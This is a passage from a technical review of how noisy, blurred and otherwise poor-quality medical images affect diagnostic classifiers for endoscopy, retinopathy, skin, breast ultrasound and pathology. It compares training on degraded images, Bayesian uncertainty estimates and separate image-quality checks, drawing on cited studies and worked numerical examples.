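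On moderate frames, sensitivity fell by 23 points but AUC fell by only 0.03. The classifier could still rank patients almost as well as before, but its scores had shifted downwards, so a lower threshold would detect some of the missed disease. On poor frames, AUC fell by 0.12, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that loss.

Jong and colleagues tentatively suggest that the classifier was trained without blurred or badly lit images. Since neither blur nor bad lighting is a feature of neoplasia, it may have classified such frames as normal. Unlike the loss of small lesions, this error could occur even when the lesion is still visible. It is also easier to correct, by adding poor-quality images of diseased patients to the training set.

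### When noise causes false alarms instead

Noise adds texture to an image, which a network may mistake for disease. Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) found both false positives and false negatives in *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, published in the Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine. They used 780 scans, labelled normal, benign or malignant, from 600 women, and compared a small custom network with the pretrained Inception V3. They added Gaussian, Poisson or speckle noise at low, moderate and high strength.

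On clean scans, Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and identified 83% of malignant cases (its malignant recall). The custom network was 72% accurate, with a malignant recall of 49%. At the highest noise strength, Poisson noise reduced Inception V3's accuracy the most, by about 32 percentage points, while Gaussian noise reduced the custom network's accuracy the most, by about 26 points. Speckle had less effect on accuracy, but severe speckle still reduced malignant recall.

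Inception V3 classified more malignant lesions as benign as the noise grew. The custom network's malignant recall sometimes rose under severe Gaussian or Poisson noise, but only because it was classifying more benign lesions as malignant. Degraded images therefore tend to cause missed disease, and there is a good explanation for this, but a developer still has to check each network and each kind of image fault.

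The absolute accuracies in this study may be too high. The dataset includes drawn outlines of the lesions, which the researchers used as extra images. They split the images into training and test sets without keeping each outline with its scan, so the test set could contain the outline of a lesion whose scan was in the training set.

Milder faults do less harm. The mammography classifier in *Quantum-SpinalNet* (2026) was 93.8% accurate on clean images, 92.6% with low Gaussian noise, 90.8% with medium noise, 91.2% with reduced contrast and 89.7% with reduced resolution. A small drop in accuracy can still come with a large relative rise in missed cancers. With reduced resolution, sensitivity fell from 95.1% to 91.8%, so the share of cancers missed rose by two thirds, from 4.9% to 8.2%.

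Skin classifiers can change their answers after even slight alterations to an image. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that simple transformations such as rotation led to false positives or false negatives on 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Predictions were also inconsistent across repeated photographs taken in the same setting. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) created a public test from 319 images of melanomas and ordinary moles. One altered version imitates low-quality photographs, and another contains small changes that should not change the diagnosis. All four networks they tested were susceptible to both kinds of alteration. The team kept the diagnoses private, which stops developers from tuning a classifier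 to the test.

### Larger pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Vision-language models are foundation models trained on images paired with text. To classify an X-ray, the model compares it with a short description of each diagnosis and chooses the closest match, so it can attempt a task without labelled examples.

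Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five of these models on seven image faults at five strengths. Four of the models were so inaccurate on clean images that degradation could lower their accuracy only a little further. On retinal photographs labelled normal or abnormal, UniMedCLIP scored 78.9% on clean images and 78.7% on degraded ones. Under impulse noise, it scored 79.06% and BioMedCLIP scored 20.94%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model gave every eye the same answer and the other gave every eye the opposite answer. Degradation would not change the accuracy of a model that did this, because its answers would not depend on the image. This is a simpler explanation for the stable scores than the one Imam and colleagues suggest, which is that the anatomy visible in retinal photographs protects models from distortion.

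The fifth model, RobustMedCLIP, is more informative. Imam and colleagues made it by fine-tuning BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images for each task. The table shows its accuracy under each fault, averaged over the five strengths. Retinal OCT (optical coherence tomography) produces cross-sectional images of the retina.

| Test images | Blood cells, 8 classes (%) | Retinal OCT, 4 classes (%) | Chest X-ray, 3 classes (%) |
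|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.1 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.3 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| Impulse noise | 19.1 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| Motion blur | 44.0 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Zoom blur | 64.1 | 42.9 | 63.2 |
| Changed brightness | 67.6 | 49.9 | 53.3 |
| Changed contrast | 48.0 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 24.1 | 28.3 | 46.5 |

No single fault is worst for every kind of image. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 48 points on blood cells and 4 on retinal OCT, while zoom blur slightly improved accuracy on chest X-rays. More clean training data did not reliably improve accuracy on degraded images. When Imam and colleagues raised the share of blood-cell training images from 7% to 10%, accuracy on clean images rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy on degraded images fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

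*BioFuse* (2026) combines several medical foundation models and tests the best combination for each dataset on MedMNIST-C. Its balanced error on clean blood-cell images was 1.2%, but its error on degraded ones was 2.1 times AlexNet's. The ratio averaged 1.64 over the 12 datasets, and BioFuse beat AlexNet only on pathology slides. Large-scale pretraining alone evidently does not make a classifier robust to poor images.

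### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Researchers have more control over artificial faults than over those that occur in a clinic. They can vary one fault at a time, and they know the true diagnosis because they started with a readable image. But artificial faults leave out much of what makes real images poor. Mucus over a lesion, or a fold in an oesophagus that is not fully expanded, hides tissue, and blurring a clear image does not reproduce this.

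*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2026) added drawn hairs, measuring scales and light reflections to 500 clean images. It describes this as a controlled stress test rather than a complete model of how real images vary.

Artificial faults also break the link between image quality and disease. Photographs of severe retinopathy are more often of poor quality than those of healthy eyes, and blurring every photograph equally removes that difference. MedMNIST-C uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which many microaneurysms disappear even before a fault is added, so its retinal results probably understate how often blur can hide early disease.

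Jong and colleagues offer a partial comparison of artificial and real faults. Their group had earlier found that pretraining networks on five million general endoscopy images, instead of everyday photographs, made them more robust to artificial blur and bad lighting. On real frames, the same pretraining raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.95 on good frames but only from 0.71 to 0.76 on poor ones, and chance could explain the improvement on poor frames. The gap between good and poor frames widened from 0.12 to 0.19, so the classifier was less robust to real faults than the artificial test had suggested.

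A stricter comparison would blur each patient's good frame until it matched the poor one, then compare the classifier's errors on the two. The paired frames allow this for blur and lighting, but Jong and colleagues report results only for the real frames. Until someone runs such a test, artificial faults are best used to find weaknesses, and the drop in performance they produce is a weak basis for predicting how many cancers a clinic would miss.

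### What training on degraded images gains

The obvious remedy is to include degraded images in training, so that the network learns to recognise disease despite the faults. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet18, giving each training image a random fault at a random strength or leaving it unchanged. The average AUC on degraded test images rose from 0.841 to 0.933.

Much of the gain depended on training the network on the same faults that appeared in the test. When Di Salvo and colleagues left one family of faults, such as blur, out of training and tested only on that family, the gain fell to 0.040. RandAugment, a general-purpose method that randomly alters training images, gave a gain of 0.039. Leaving the tested faults out of training reduced the gain from 0.163 to 0.068 for skin images and from 0.093 to 0.009 for microscope images of tissue.

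Even when training and test noise match exactly, accuracy can be the wrong thing to improve. In the breast ultrasound study, training on severe Gaussian noise raised the custom network's accuracy on equally noisy images from about 46% to 72%, the same as on clean scans. (The study's headline gain of 56.5% is this 26-point increase divided by the original 46.) But malignant recall fell for both networks under this noise.

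| Training | Malignant scans identified, of 20 | Other scans classified correctly, of 80 | Accuracy (%) | Malignant recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans only | 16 | 30 | 46 | 80 |
| Matching noise | 10 | 62 | 72 | 50 |

Training a network to maximise overall accuracy favours missing six more cancers if that means 32 fewer errors on the other scans, a trade a clinic would probably reject. Developers can give missed cancers more weight in training or afterwards lower the threshold for classifying a scan as malignant, but first they have to report recall for malignant scans separately.

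Training on real poor-quality images seems to help more than training on artificially degraded ones. Jong and colleagues added motion blur, focal blur and lighting changes to their training images but saw no substantial improvement on real poor frames. They then trained on about 12,000 video frames of varied quality from the same patients, which raised the AUC on poor frames from 0.71 to 0.76. A training set of varied frames no larger than the original set showed a similar trend, so variety mattered as well as quantity.

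| Change to the original classifier | AUC, good frames | AUC, moderate frames | AUC, poor frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Varied video frames | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Endoscopic pretraining | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Transformer-based network | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The transformer did worst on poor frames when used alone, although a transformer had been the most robust network on MedMNIST-C. Jong and colleagues suspect that a thousand training images were too few for it. With all three changes, sensitivity on poor frames rose from 47% to 78%, and specificity fell from 83% to 77%.

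Artificial changes to an image can work well when software also causes the real ones. Endoscopy processors sharpen and recolour the picture before the doctor sees it, and software can reproduce each setting exactly. In *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) trained a newer system on images with these settings and tested it on 16 versions of the same images. Over the middle half of the settings, the older system's sensitivity varied from 81% to 94%, and the newer system's from 89% to 92%. The newer system also had five other improvements, so training on these settings may not explain the whole difference.

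The same study repeated the test with good, moderate and poor frames in 122 patients. On poor frames, the newer system's sensitivity for neoplastic frames was 78%, compared with 61% for the older one, and its specificity was also higher. But the newer system still did worse than on good frames, where its sensitivity was 94%. Training may not be able to close some of that gap, because a lesion covered by mucus is not in the image.

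## Does uncertainty rise when the image is poor?

When blur or mucus completely obscures a lesion, better training may not help the classifier detect it, but the classifier could still flag its answer to a doctor as unreliable. Experiments only partly support this. In the main controlled experiment, a Bayesian network's average uncertainty rose as researchers added noise. Uncertain answers are also wrong more often than certain ones. But classifiers also give wrong answers with low uncertainty on degraded images. Researchers have rarely checked whether the photographs that doctors call ungradable are the ones with the highest uncertainty.

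### Three claims that need separate tests

The claim that uncertainty reveals poor images can mean that average uncertainty is higher on poor images than on good ones, that sorting images from most to least uncertain places poor images above good ones, or that the same sorting places wrong answers above right ones, whatever caused the errors.

Uncertainty can be higher on average for poor images, higher for most poor images than for clear ones, or higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and any of these can hold without the others. Suppose 100 clear photographs all have an uncertainty of 0.20. Among blurred copies of them, 20 have an uncertainty of 0.70 and 80 have 0.10. The average rises from 0.20 to 0.22, but a random blurred photograph has higher uncertainty than a random clear one only 20% of the time. If the classifier's mistakes are all among the 80, its wrong answers also have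 lower uncertainty, on average, than its right ones.

A clinic can use uncertainty to decide which photographs to retake if poor images generally score higher than good ones. Choosing which results a doctor should read requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones. A rise in average uncertainty is mainly useful for monitoring, for example to notice that a camera has drifted out of focus.

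Most of the retinopathy studies tested only whether wrong answers received higher uncertainty than correct ones, by plotting accuracy or AUC as the most uncertain images were removed. A good curve does not prove that uncertainty responds to image quality, because many errors occur on clear photographs of borderline disease.

### Why uncertainty should rise, and why it may not

Uncertainty should rise on poor images for two reasons. First, blur removes evidence, and with less evidence the class probabilities should move towards the frequency of each diagnosis among patients. Second, a poor image may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make networks that agree on ordinary photographs less likely to agree on this one.

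Missing evidence raises entropy only to a limited extent, even in an ideal classifier. About 19% of the Kaggle test photographs show referable disease, meaning moderate retinopathy or worse. For a completely black photograph, the best estimate of the chance of referable disease would therefore be close to 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A sharp photograph on the border between mild and moderate disease might get a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Sorting by entropy would then rank the sharp photograph as more uncertain than the black one, even though the classifier had made no mistake.

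A real classifier may not even return to 0.2. A blurred diseased retina can look healthy, so the classifier might give it a 0.04 chance of disease, with an entropy of only 0.17 nats. Jong and colleagues saw a similar shift towards "normal" on poor-quality endoscopy frames.

Averaging several networks does not correct this when they all make the same mistake. Suppose five networks give the blurred retina probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. Their mutual information is about 0.003 nats, which means they agree almost perfectly. This is plausible because dropout variants and ensemble members normally learn from the same photographs.

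Unfamiliar images do not always produce disagreement either. Leibig and colleagues illustrated this with a small dropout network that separated two classes of points on a plane. Uncertainty was high wherever a different boundary between the classes could plausibly run. A point far from all the training data could therefore still have low uncertainty if it lay well to one side of every plausible boundary.

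### The 2017 retinopathy study

Leibig and colleagues ran an early large test of dropout uncertainty in disease detection. They started from the network of a successful Kaggle competitor and added dropout, which switched off 20% of the units, after each convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image with small filters). They trained one version to detect any retinopathy and another to detect moderate disease or worse. For each photograph, they used the average of the sampled probabilities to make the diagnosis and the standard deviation to measure uncertainty. The network correctly classified one healthy eye, with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, but wrongly called another diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

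They then simulated a clinic that refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor and measured AUC on the rest. They tested this on 53,576 Kaggle photographs and 1,200 from a separate collection called Messidor.

| Photographs and task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
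| Messidor, any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referring 20% of the Kaggle photographs raised accuracy at detecting any retinopathy in the rest from about 87% to 90%. The study compared the results with two British screening standards. The NHS asked for 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the British Diabetic Association had earlier recommended 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On Messidor the networks met both standards without referring anyone. On Kaggle they had to refer between 0% and 30% of cases, depending on the standard, the task and the network. Referring 20% of the Kaggle test set would be a lot of work, since that is more than 10,700 photographs.

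Leibig and colleagues also referred cases based on the output of the same network with dropout switched off. This helped less, and in detecting any retinopathy it did worse than random referral until about 30% of cases had been referred to the doctor. They concluded that their results depended on Bayesian methods.

Later work weakens that conclusion. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, found that an ordinary network gave useful uncertainty estimates on the same kind of photographs. Referring half the cases raised its AUC from 0.950 to 0.974, and that of Monte Carlo dropout from 0.957 to 0.984. They attributed the ordinary network's useful estimates to stronger measures against overfitting during training. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure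 Detection*, found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall of many methods for detecting a classifier's failures.

The 2017 study also found that one cause of the network's uncertainty was borderline disease. Mild and moderate cases dominated the most uncertain group when the task was to detect moderate retinopathy or worse, and healthy and mild cases did when the task was to detect any retinopathy. Among cases of intermediate uncertainty, the mix of grades was close to that of the whole test set, so borderline disease was not the only cause.

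Patients whose two eyes had different labels were another source of uncertainty, although the network processed each eye separately and had no information about the disagreement. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from these patients, compared with about 8% of those kept. Doctors would also want to re-examine these patients, so the uncertainty partly matched clinical judgement.

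The results were less encouraging when Leibig and colleagues gave the retinal networks 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. Average uncertainty was highest on these, followed by the Kaggle and then the Messidor retinal photographs, but the Kaggle and ImageNet values overlapped too much for uncertainty to reliably separate retinas from ordinary objects. The networks were already uncertain about many retinal photographs because the boundary between health and disease is vague. A separate program that learned how the network's internal features normally look on retinal photographs picked out the ImageNet pictures much more clearly.

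This is relevant to ungradable photographs but not conclusive, because Leibig and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, not whether it was higher for poor photographs than for good ones. They suggested at one point that their method could, without a purpose-built detector, find images that harm performance, but in their discussion they called the overlap between uncertain and ungradable images unclear. The quality grades that Fu and colleagues published two years later would now make it fairly easy to compare uncertainty on poor and good photographs.

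### Do errors still stand out on unfamiliar photographs?

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) turned the referral test into a public benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They argued that a model must recognise when camera artefacts have made a photograph unreliable. They trained networks on the Kaggle photographs and also tested them on APTOS, a collection from India with different cameras and patients, but they did not score clear photographs separately from those with artefacts.

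*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the benchmark with more methods and a network about ten times larger. It describes the APTOS photographs as much noisier than the Kaggle ones, with distinct visual artefacts.

Both studies report accuracy before and after referring the most uncertain half of cases. We can calculate from these figures what share of the errors fell in the referred half. Random referral would catch 50% of them.

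| Study | Method | Errors caught, Kaggle (%) | Errors caught, APTOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues | Single network | 56 | 52 |
| Filos and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 72 | 63 |
| Filos and colleagues | Deep ensemble | 67 | 63 |
| Band and colleagues | Single network | 82 | 55 |
| Band and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 86 | 55 |
| Band and colleagues | Deep ensemble | 86 | 70 |
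| Band and colleagues | Ensemble of variational networks | 81 | 76 |

Every method caught a smaller share of errors on APTOS. In the newer study, dropout detected errors very well on Kaggle but barely better than chance on APTOS. The performance of ensembles dropped less, so disagreement between separately trained networks may be more dependable on unfamiliar photographs than disagreement between variants of one network.

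Band and colleagues were more critical, concluding that using uncertainty to refer APTOS patients harms performance. They based this on AUC for the remaining photographs, which for dropout fell from 0.940 with no referral to 0.874 with half referred and 0.653 with 70% referred, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%. Jaskari and colleagues also found that AUC on APTOS fell with referral for all the models they had trained on the Kaggle data.

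AUC and accuracy can diverge because referral changes which patients remain. For example, if 100 eyes remain, 12 of them diseased, and the network gives all of them almost the same low score, accuracy is 88% but AUC is about 0.5, because the scores no longer separate diseased eyes from healthy ones. The remaining errors are confident, which is dangerous, but referral did not create them. If doctors read the referred cases correctly, the total number of errors can only fall. A fairer criticism is that selecting cases by uncertainty was hardly better than selecting them at random.

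Band and colleagues found that the ordinary single network had an accuracy of 85.4% but an AUC of 0.554 on the least uncertain 30% of APTOS photographs. An AUC that low still means that the network gets more than a quarter of either the diseased or the healthy eyes wrong, which the overall accuracy does not show.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of image quality. APTOS differs from Kaggle in country, patients, equipment and graders as well as in noise, and any of these differences could make errors harder to find. Jaskari and colleagues add that graders may judge a poor photograph partly by what they expect from the patient's age, type of diabetes and earlier treatment. Some of the classifier's confident but apparent errors on poor photographs may therefore be mistakes in the reference labels.

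Band and colleagues also varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, but this blur is part of the standard preparation of every photograph, including the training images. Varying it therefore did not test the network on degraded images.

### A hospital's own photographs

Until 2022 these tests relied on public benchmark collections. Jaskari and colleagues added photographs from routine care in Central Finland and compared nine approximate Bayesian methods, ranking cases by predictive entropy. On the two-class task of detecting moderate or worse disease, networks trained and tested on the Finnish photographs mostly improved when the highest-entropy cases were referred to a doctor. With half the cases referred, the AUC for dropout rose from 0.969 to 0.986.

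On the five-grade scale, which matters more for planning treatment, referral made the results worse. Quadratic weighted kappa for the same method fell from 0.803 with no referral to 0.753 with 30% referred and 0.721 with half referred. Only one of the nine methods improved, and the gain was slight.

Entropy ignores how far apart the grades are. A network that splits its probability equally between "none" and "mild" has the same entropy as one that splits it between "none" and "proliferative", although quadratic kappa penalises confusing the second pair 16 times as heavily. Jaskari and colleagues therefore devised QWK-Risk, which ranks cases by the expected penalty for an error under quadratic kappa. With it, kappa on the Finnish photographs rose from 0.803 to 0.886 at 50% referral.

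The improvement did not carry over to APTOS. For dropout networks trained on the Kaggle photographs, referring half the APTOS cases by entropy raised five-grade kappa from 0.830 to 0.959, while referring half by QWK-Risk lowered it to 0.514. The opposite happened in Finland, where QWK-Risk worked and entropy failed. Entropy referral also lowered two-class AUC on APTOS, even though it raised kappa there.

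Kappa is hard to interpret after referral for much the same reason as AUC. If 96 of the 100 remaining eyes are healthy, four have moderate disease, and the network classifies them all as healthy, accuracy is 96% but kappa is zero. Some of the apparent failures may therefore reflect the shrinking number of diseased eyes among the remaining cases. A count of missed cases at each level of referral would be much easier for a clinic to use.

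### Adding noise on purpose

*Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (Ahmed, Dera and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment relevant to all three claims. The researchers trained a Bayesian network on clean images and then added Gaussian noise to the test images. They used three public collections of 28-by-28-pixel images: bowel tissue in nine classes (PathMNIST), skin lesions in seven (DermaMNIST), and CT images of eleven organs (OrganAMNIST).

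Their method gives every weight a mean and a variance, and uses approximate formulas to carry both through each layer. A single pass then produces a prediction and a variance, which serves as the uncertainty, without sampling networks. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the network abstains and a person reviews the image.

The table gives results for the most lenient of their three fixed thresholds. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of all images that the network misclassified without abstaining.

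| Images | Noise | Accuracy before abstaining (%) | Abstained (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Errors that passed (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | None | 84.3 | 36.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| Bowel tissue | Medium | 65.4 | 63.6 | 93.9 | 2.2 |
| Bowel tissue | High | 35.0 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 3.5 |
| Skin lesions | None | 73.3 | 35.6 | 87.4 | 8.1 |
| Skin lesions | Medium | 68.3 | 46.1 | 84.0 | 8.6 |
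| Skin lesions | High | 63.4 | 58.9 | 78.1 | 9.0 |
| CT organs | None | 90.2 | 22.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |
| CT organs | Medium | 78.1 | 34.6 | 91.0 | 5.9 |
| CT organs | High | 42.5 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 16.4 |

Median variance and the share of abstentions both rose with noise in all three collections. Part of this rise in uncertainty came from the growing number of wrong answers, which had high variance even on nearly clean images. On bowel tissue, the median variance for all answers changed by a factor of about 10,000 across the noise levels, but for wrong answers alone it changed by a factor of only 2.7.

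The abstention rates also give a rough test of whether poor images get higher uncertainty than good ones. The threshold would flag 78% of the very noisy images and 36% of the clean ones for bowel tissue, 59% and 36% for skin lesions, and 59% and 22% for CT organs. Noisy images therefore tend to get higher uncertainty, but a clinic that retook every flagged image would repeat many good ones and miss many poor ones.

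Wrong answers generally had higher uncertainty than right ones in every collection, since accuracy was always higher on the images left after abstaining than on the full set. How much protection abstaining gave varied widely. On bowel tissue, the share of all images that received a wrong answer and were not flagged for review stayed near 3%, even as accuracy before abstaining fell from 84% to 35%. On CT organs, that share rose from 1.5% to 16.4%. Noise was stronger relative to the image in the CT test than in the others, which probably explains some of the difference.

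A stricter threshold would reduce the CT errors to about 2% of all images under high noise, but it would mean abstaining on 90% of those images. It would also mean abstaining on 46% of the clean CT images, although the network classified 90% of those correctly. Ahmed and colleagues chose the fixed thresholds after seeing how variance behaved on the noisy test images, so a clinic choosing its threshold in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

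Two more recent studies provide less evidence than their descriptions suggest. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* (Vijayan, Veerapu and Nisha, 2026) tested a classifier on 2,800 retinal OCT images in eight classes, with mild changes to noise, blur and brightness. Accuracy was 98.39% on the original images and between 98.04% and 98.50% on the altered ones. The largest drop was about ten extra errors. Training had included random blur and brightness changes, so the altered test images resembled the training data. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so images of the same eye may appear in both the training and test sets.

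Vijayan and colleagues also ran each test image through the network 50 times with dropout on, and reported an average variance of 0.00064. This figure is for the original test images, so it does not show whether the variance rose on altered ones. They do report that calibration stayed about the same after the alterations. A good classifier should behave this way when the changes are too mild to cause errors, because higher uncertainty would only have led to needless referrals.

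Ramalingam, Riaz and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, replaced the last layer of a retinopathy network with a variational one and rejected every prediction with a confidence below 0.7. The network rejected 25.5% of cases and was 89.9% accurate on the rest, with an expected calibration error of 0.022. They do not state its accuracy before rejection, so the gain is unclear. They conclude that the model withstood simulated noise and blur, but report no results for such images. The study provides evidence about rejecting uncertain cases in general, but does not show whether the rejected photographs were poor.

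### Confident errors on degraded images

A doctor who reviews only uncertain cases will miss wrong diagnoses made with high confidence. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls these silent failures. They occur when the classifier misdiagnoses an image and the confidence measure fails to flag the error.

The ordinary networks that Ahmed and colleagues trained for comparison show how bad this can get. The study reports average softmax confidence minus accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the average confidence.

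| Images | Accuracy, least noise (%) | Average confidence, least noise (%) | Accuracy, most noise (%) | Average confidence, most noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 83 | 96 | 11 | 91 |
| Skin lesions | 74 | 91 | 11 | 99 |
| CT organs | 90 | 96 | 20 | 99 |

On skin lesions and CT organs, the network became more confident as its accuracy fell sharply. Even the claim about averages fails here, and an alarm set to detect low average confidence would not have gone off. Accuracy on the seven kinds of skin lesion was 11%, below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the noise pushed most images towards the same few wrong diagnoses.

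The Bayesian network did better under random noise but could still make confident errors. Ahmed and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to mislead a classifier. As one attack on the bowel tissue images grew stronger, accuracy fell from 49% to 21%, but median variance also fell, from 0.16 to 0.03. When the network abstained on the most uncertain 57% of images, its accuracy on the rest was only 31%. No camera would produce such changes by accident, but they show that uncertainty need not rise with the damage, since it depends on where a change moves the image relative to the network's class boundaries.

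Confident errors also appear on real photographs. Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with moderate retinopathy at most, then tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease. Every eye in the test set needed referral, so every error was a missed case. The ordinary single network and two of the variational methods assigned low uncertainty to many of their errors. The dropout network made no errors on the remaining cases once it had referred about half of them. The ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same result.

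The absence of severe disease from the networks' training data may be enough to explain those missed cases. But photographs of proliferative disease are often of poor quality, so blur and bleeding may have hidden the lesions in some of these eyes. Separating the two explanations would require splitting the errors by image quality.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* distinguishes image corruption from unfamiliar forms of a disease and from a change of clinic, scanner or protocol. The eyes with severe disease mainly test unfamiliar forms, and APTOS mainly tests a change of setting, so artificial noise is the clearest test of corruption. The study compared the common confidence measures on medical images under such changes, and none reliably prevented silent failures. For example, ConfidNet, an add-on network trained only to estimate whether a classifier is right,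 gave high confidence to some wrong diagnoses on magnified photographs of skin lesions.

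## Is a separate image-quality check better than the classifier's own uncertainty?

A classifier can be confidently wrong about a blurred photograph, so some screening systems check image quality separately before attempting a diagnosis. The check is usually a second model, trained on images that human readers have labelled gradable or ungradable. If an image fails, the system prompts the operator to retake it. The little direct evidence suggests that such a check finds badly degraded images more reliably than the classifier's uncertainty does. Uncertainty is more useful for finding mistakes on readable images.

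### Poor images and hard cases

A sharp photograph can be hard to classify if it shows one faint dot that might be a microaneurysm or a speck of pigment. A second sharp photograph would probably leave the same doubt. Diagnostic uncertainty should be high in this case, even though the photograph should pass a quality check. A blurred photograph can be easy to classify if it still shows a large haemorrhage. It should fail the quality check, but its diagnostic uncertainty should be low.

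In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 are ungradable. A quality check correctly rejects 90 of these but also rejects 45 good photographs. An uncertainty threshold rejects the same total, 135, but only 40 of them are ungradable.

Suppose also that the classifier would misdiagnose 30 of the ungradable photographs and 40 of the good ones. The uncertainty threshold rejects 25 of the 40 errors on good photographs, since it is designed to find hard cases. Otherwise, each method is as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one.

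| | Quality check | Uncertainty threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 135 | 135 |
| Ungradable photographs rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Good photographs rejected | 45 | 95 |
| Photographs passed | 865 | 865 |
| Ungradable photographs passed | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong diagnoses passed | 41 | 33 |

The threshold passes six times as many ungradable photographs as the quality check. If staff retook every rejected photograph, 67% of the retakes would be justified under the quality check and 30% under the threshold. But the threshold passes fewer wrong diagnoses, because most of the errors in this example are on good photographs. If the classifier misdiagnosed 60 of the ungradable photographs instead of 30, the quality check would pass fewer errors (44, compared with 51 for the threshold).

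A clinic could also use both methods. If they rejected photographs independently of each other, only about 16 wrong diagnoses would pass, but staff would have to deal with about 229 rejected photographs.

### How well do quality models work?

Pinto and colleagues trained the gradability classifier in NaIA-RD on 8,744 photographs from their hospital in Navarre. A photograph counted as gradable if it was clear enough to locate small haemorrhages, especially near the macula, and at least 80% of it was readable. Labellers could adjust brightness and contrast first, so that the classifier would not learn to reject photographs with easily fixed faults. NaIA-RD runs its disease classifier even on photographs that fail the gradability check, and reports both scores.

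| Test images | Ungradable | Gradable | Ungradable images caught (%) | Gradable images wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes from the same hospital | 15 | 474 | 53 | 3 |
| OIA-DDR, a collection from 147 hospitals | 346 | 3,759 | 100 | 38 |
| Kaggle photographs graded by Fu and colleagues | 3,215 | 13,029 | 87 | 14 |

The 53% comes from only 15 eyes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 80%. On OIA-DDR, the classifier caught every ungradable photograph but also rejected about 1,430 good ones, which made up four in five of its rejections. This is probably because the OIA-DDR graders assigned a retinopathy grade whenever they could, while the Navarre standard required a clear view of most of the retina. A clinic that buys a quality check will therefore be judging its photographs by someone else's standard.

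König, Seeböck and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment of colour fundus and fluorescein angiography images using deep learning*, trained one quality model for colour photographs of the retina and another for fluorescein angiograms, which are retinal photographs taken after an injection of dye that makes the blood vessels stand out. The models give an overall quality score and separate scores for faults such as poor focus and contrast, so the photographer knows what to correct.

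The AUC for overall quality was 0.963 for colour photographs and 0.918 for angiograms. The models agreed with the main grader on 91.9% of test photographs and 83.0% of test angiograms, slightly more often than a second human grader did (90.4% and 78.0%).

These models score each image 16 times using Monte Carlo dropout, then output the mean and variance of the scores. The variance estimates how reliable the quality score is, but doesn't measure uncertainty about the diagnosis. It can be close to zero for a badly blurred photograph, because all 16 passes give it a similarly poor score. König and colleagues found the highest variance on images with middling quality scores.

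Variance did help to find the model's mistakes about image quality. When König and colleagues removed the most uncertain 30% of cases, accuracy, averaged over the overall score and the individual faults, rose from 81% to 87% for colour photographs and from 78% to 88% for angiograms. A clinic could ask a person to judge the uncertain images and use the model for the rest.

Some of the models' mistakes were understandable. In one angiogram, the model mistook bright spots caused by disease for image noise. If a quality check often made this mistake, it would reject good images from the patients who most need a diagnosis.

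### Comparing the two on the same photographs

Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, come closest to a direct comparison. They trained a network to label retinal photographs as normal or abnormal and to detect 24 diseases. They called a decision unsafe if the normal-or-abnormal label was wrong or the network missed any disease.

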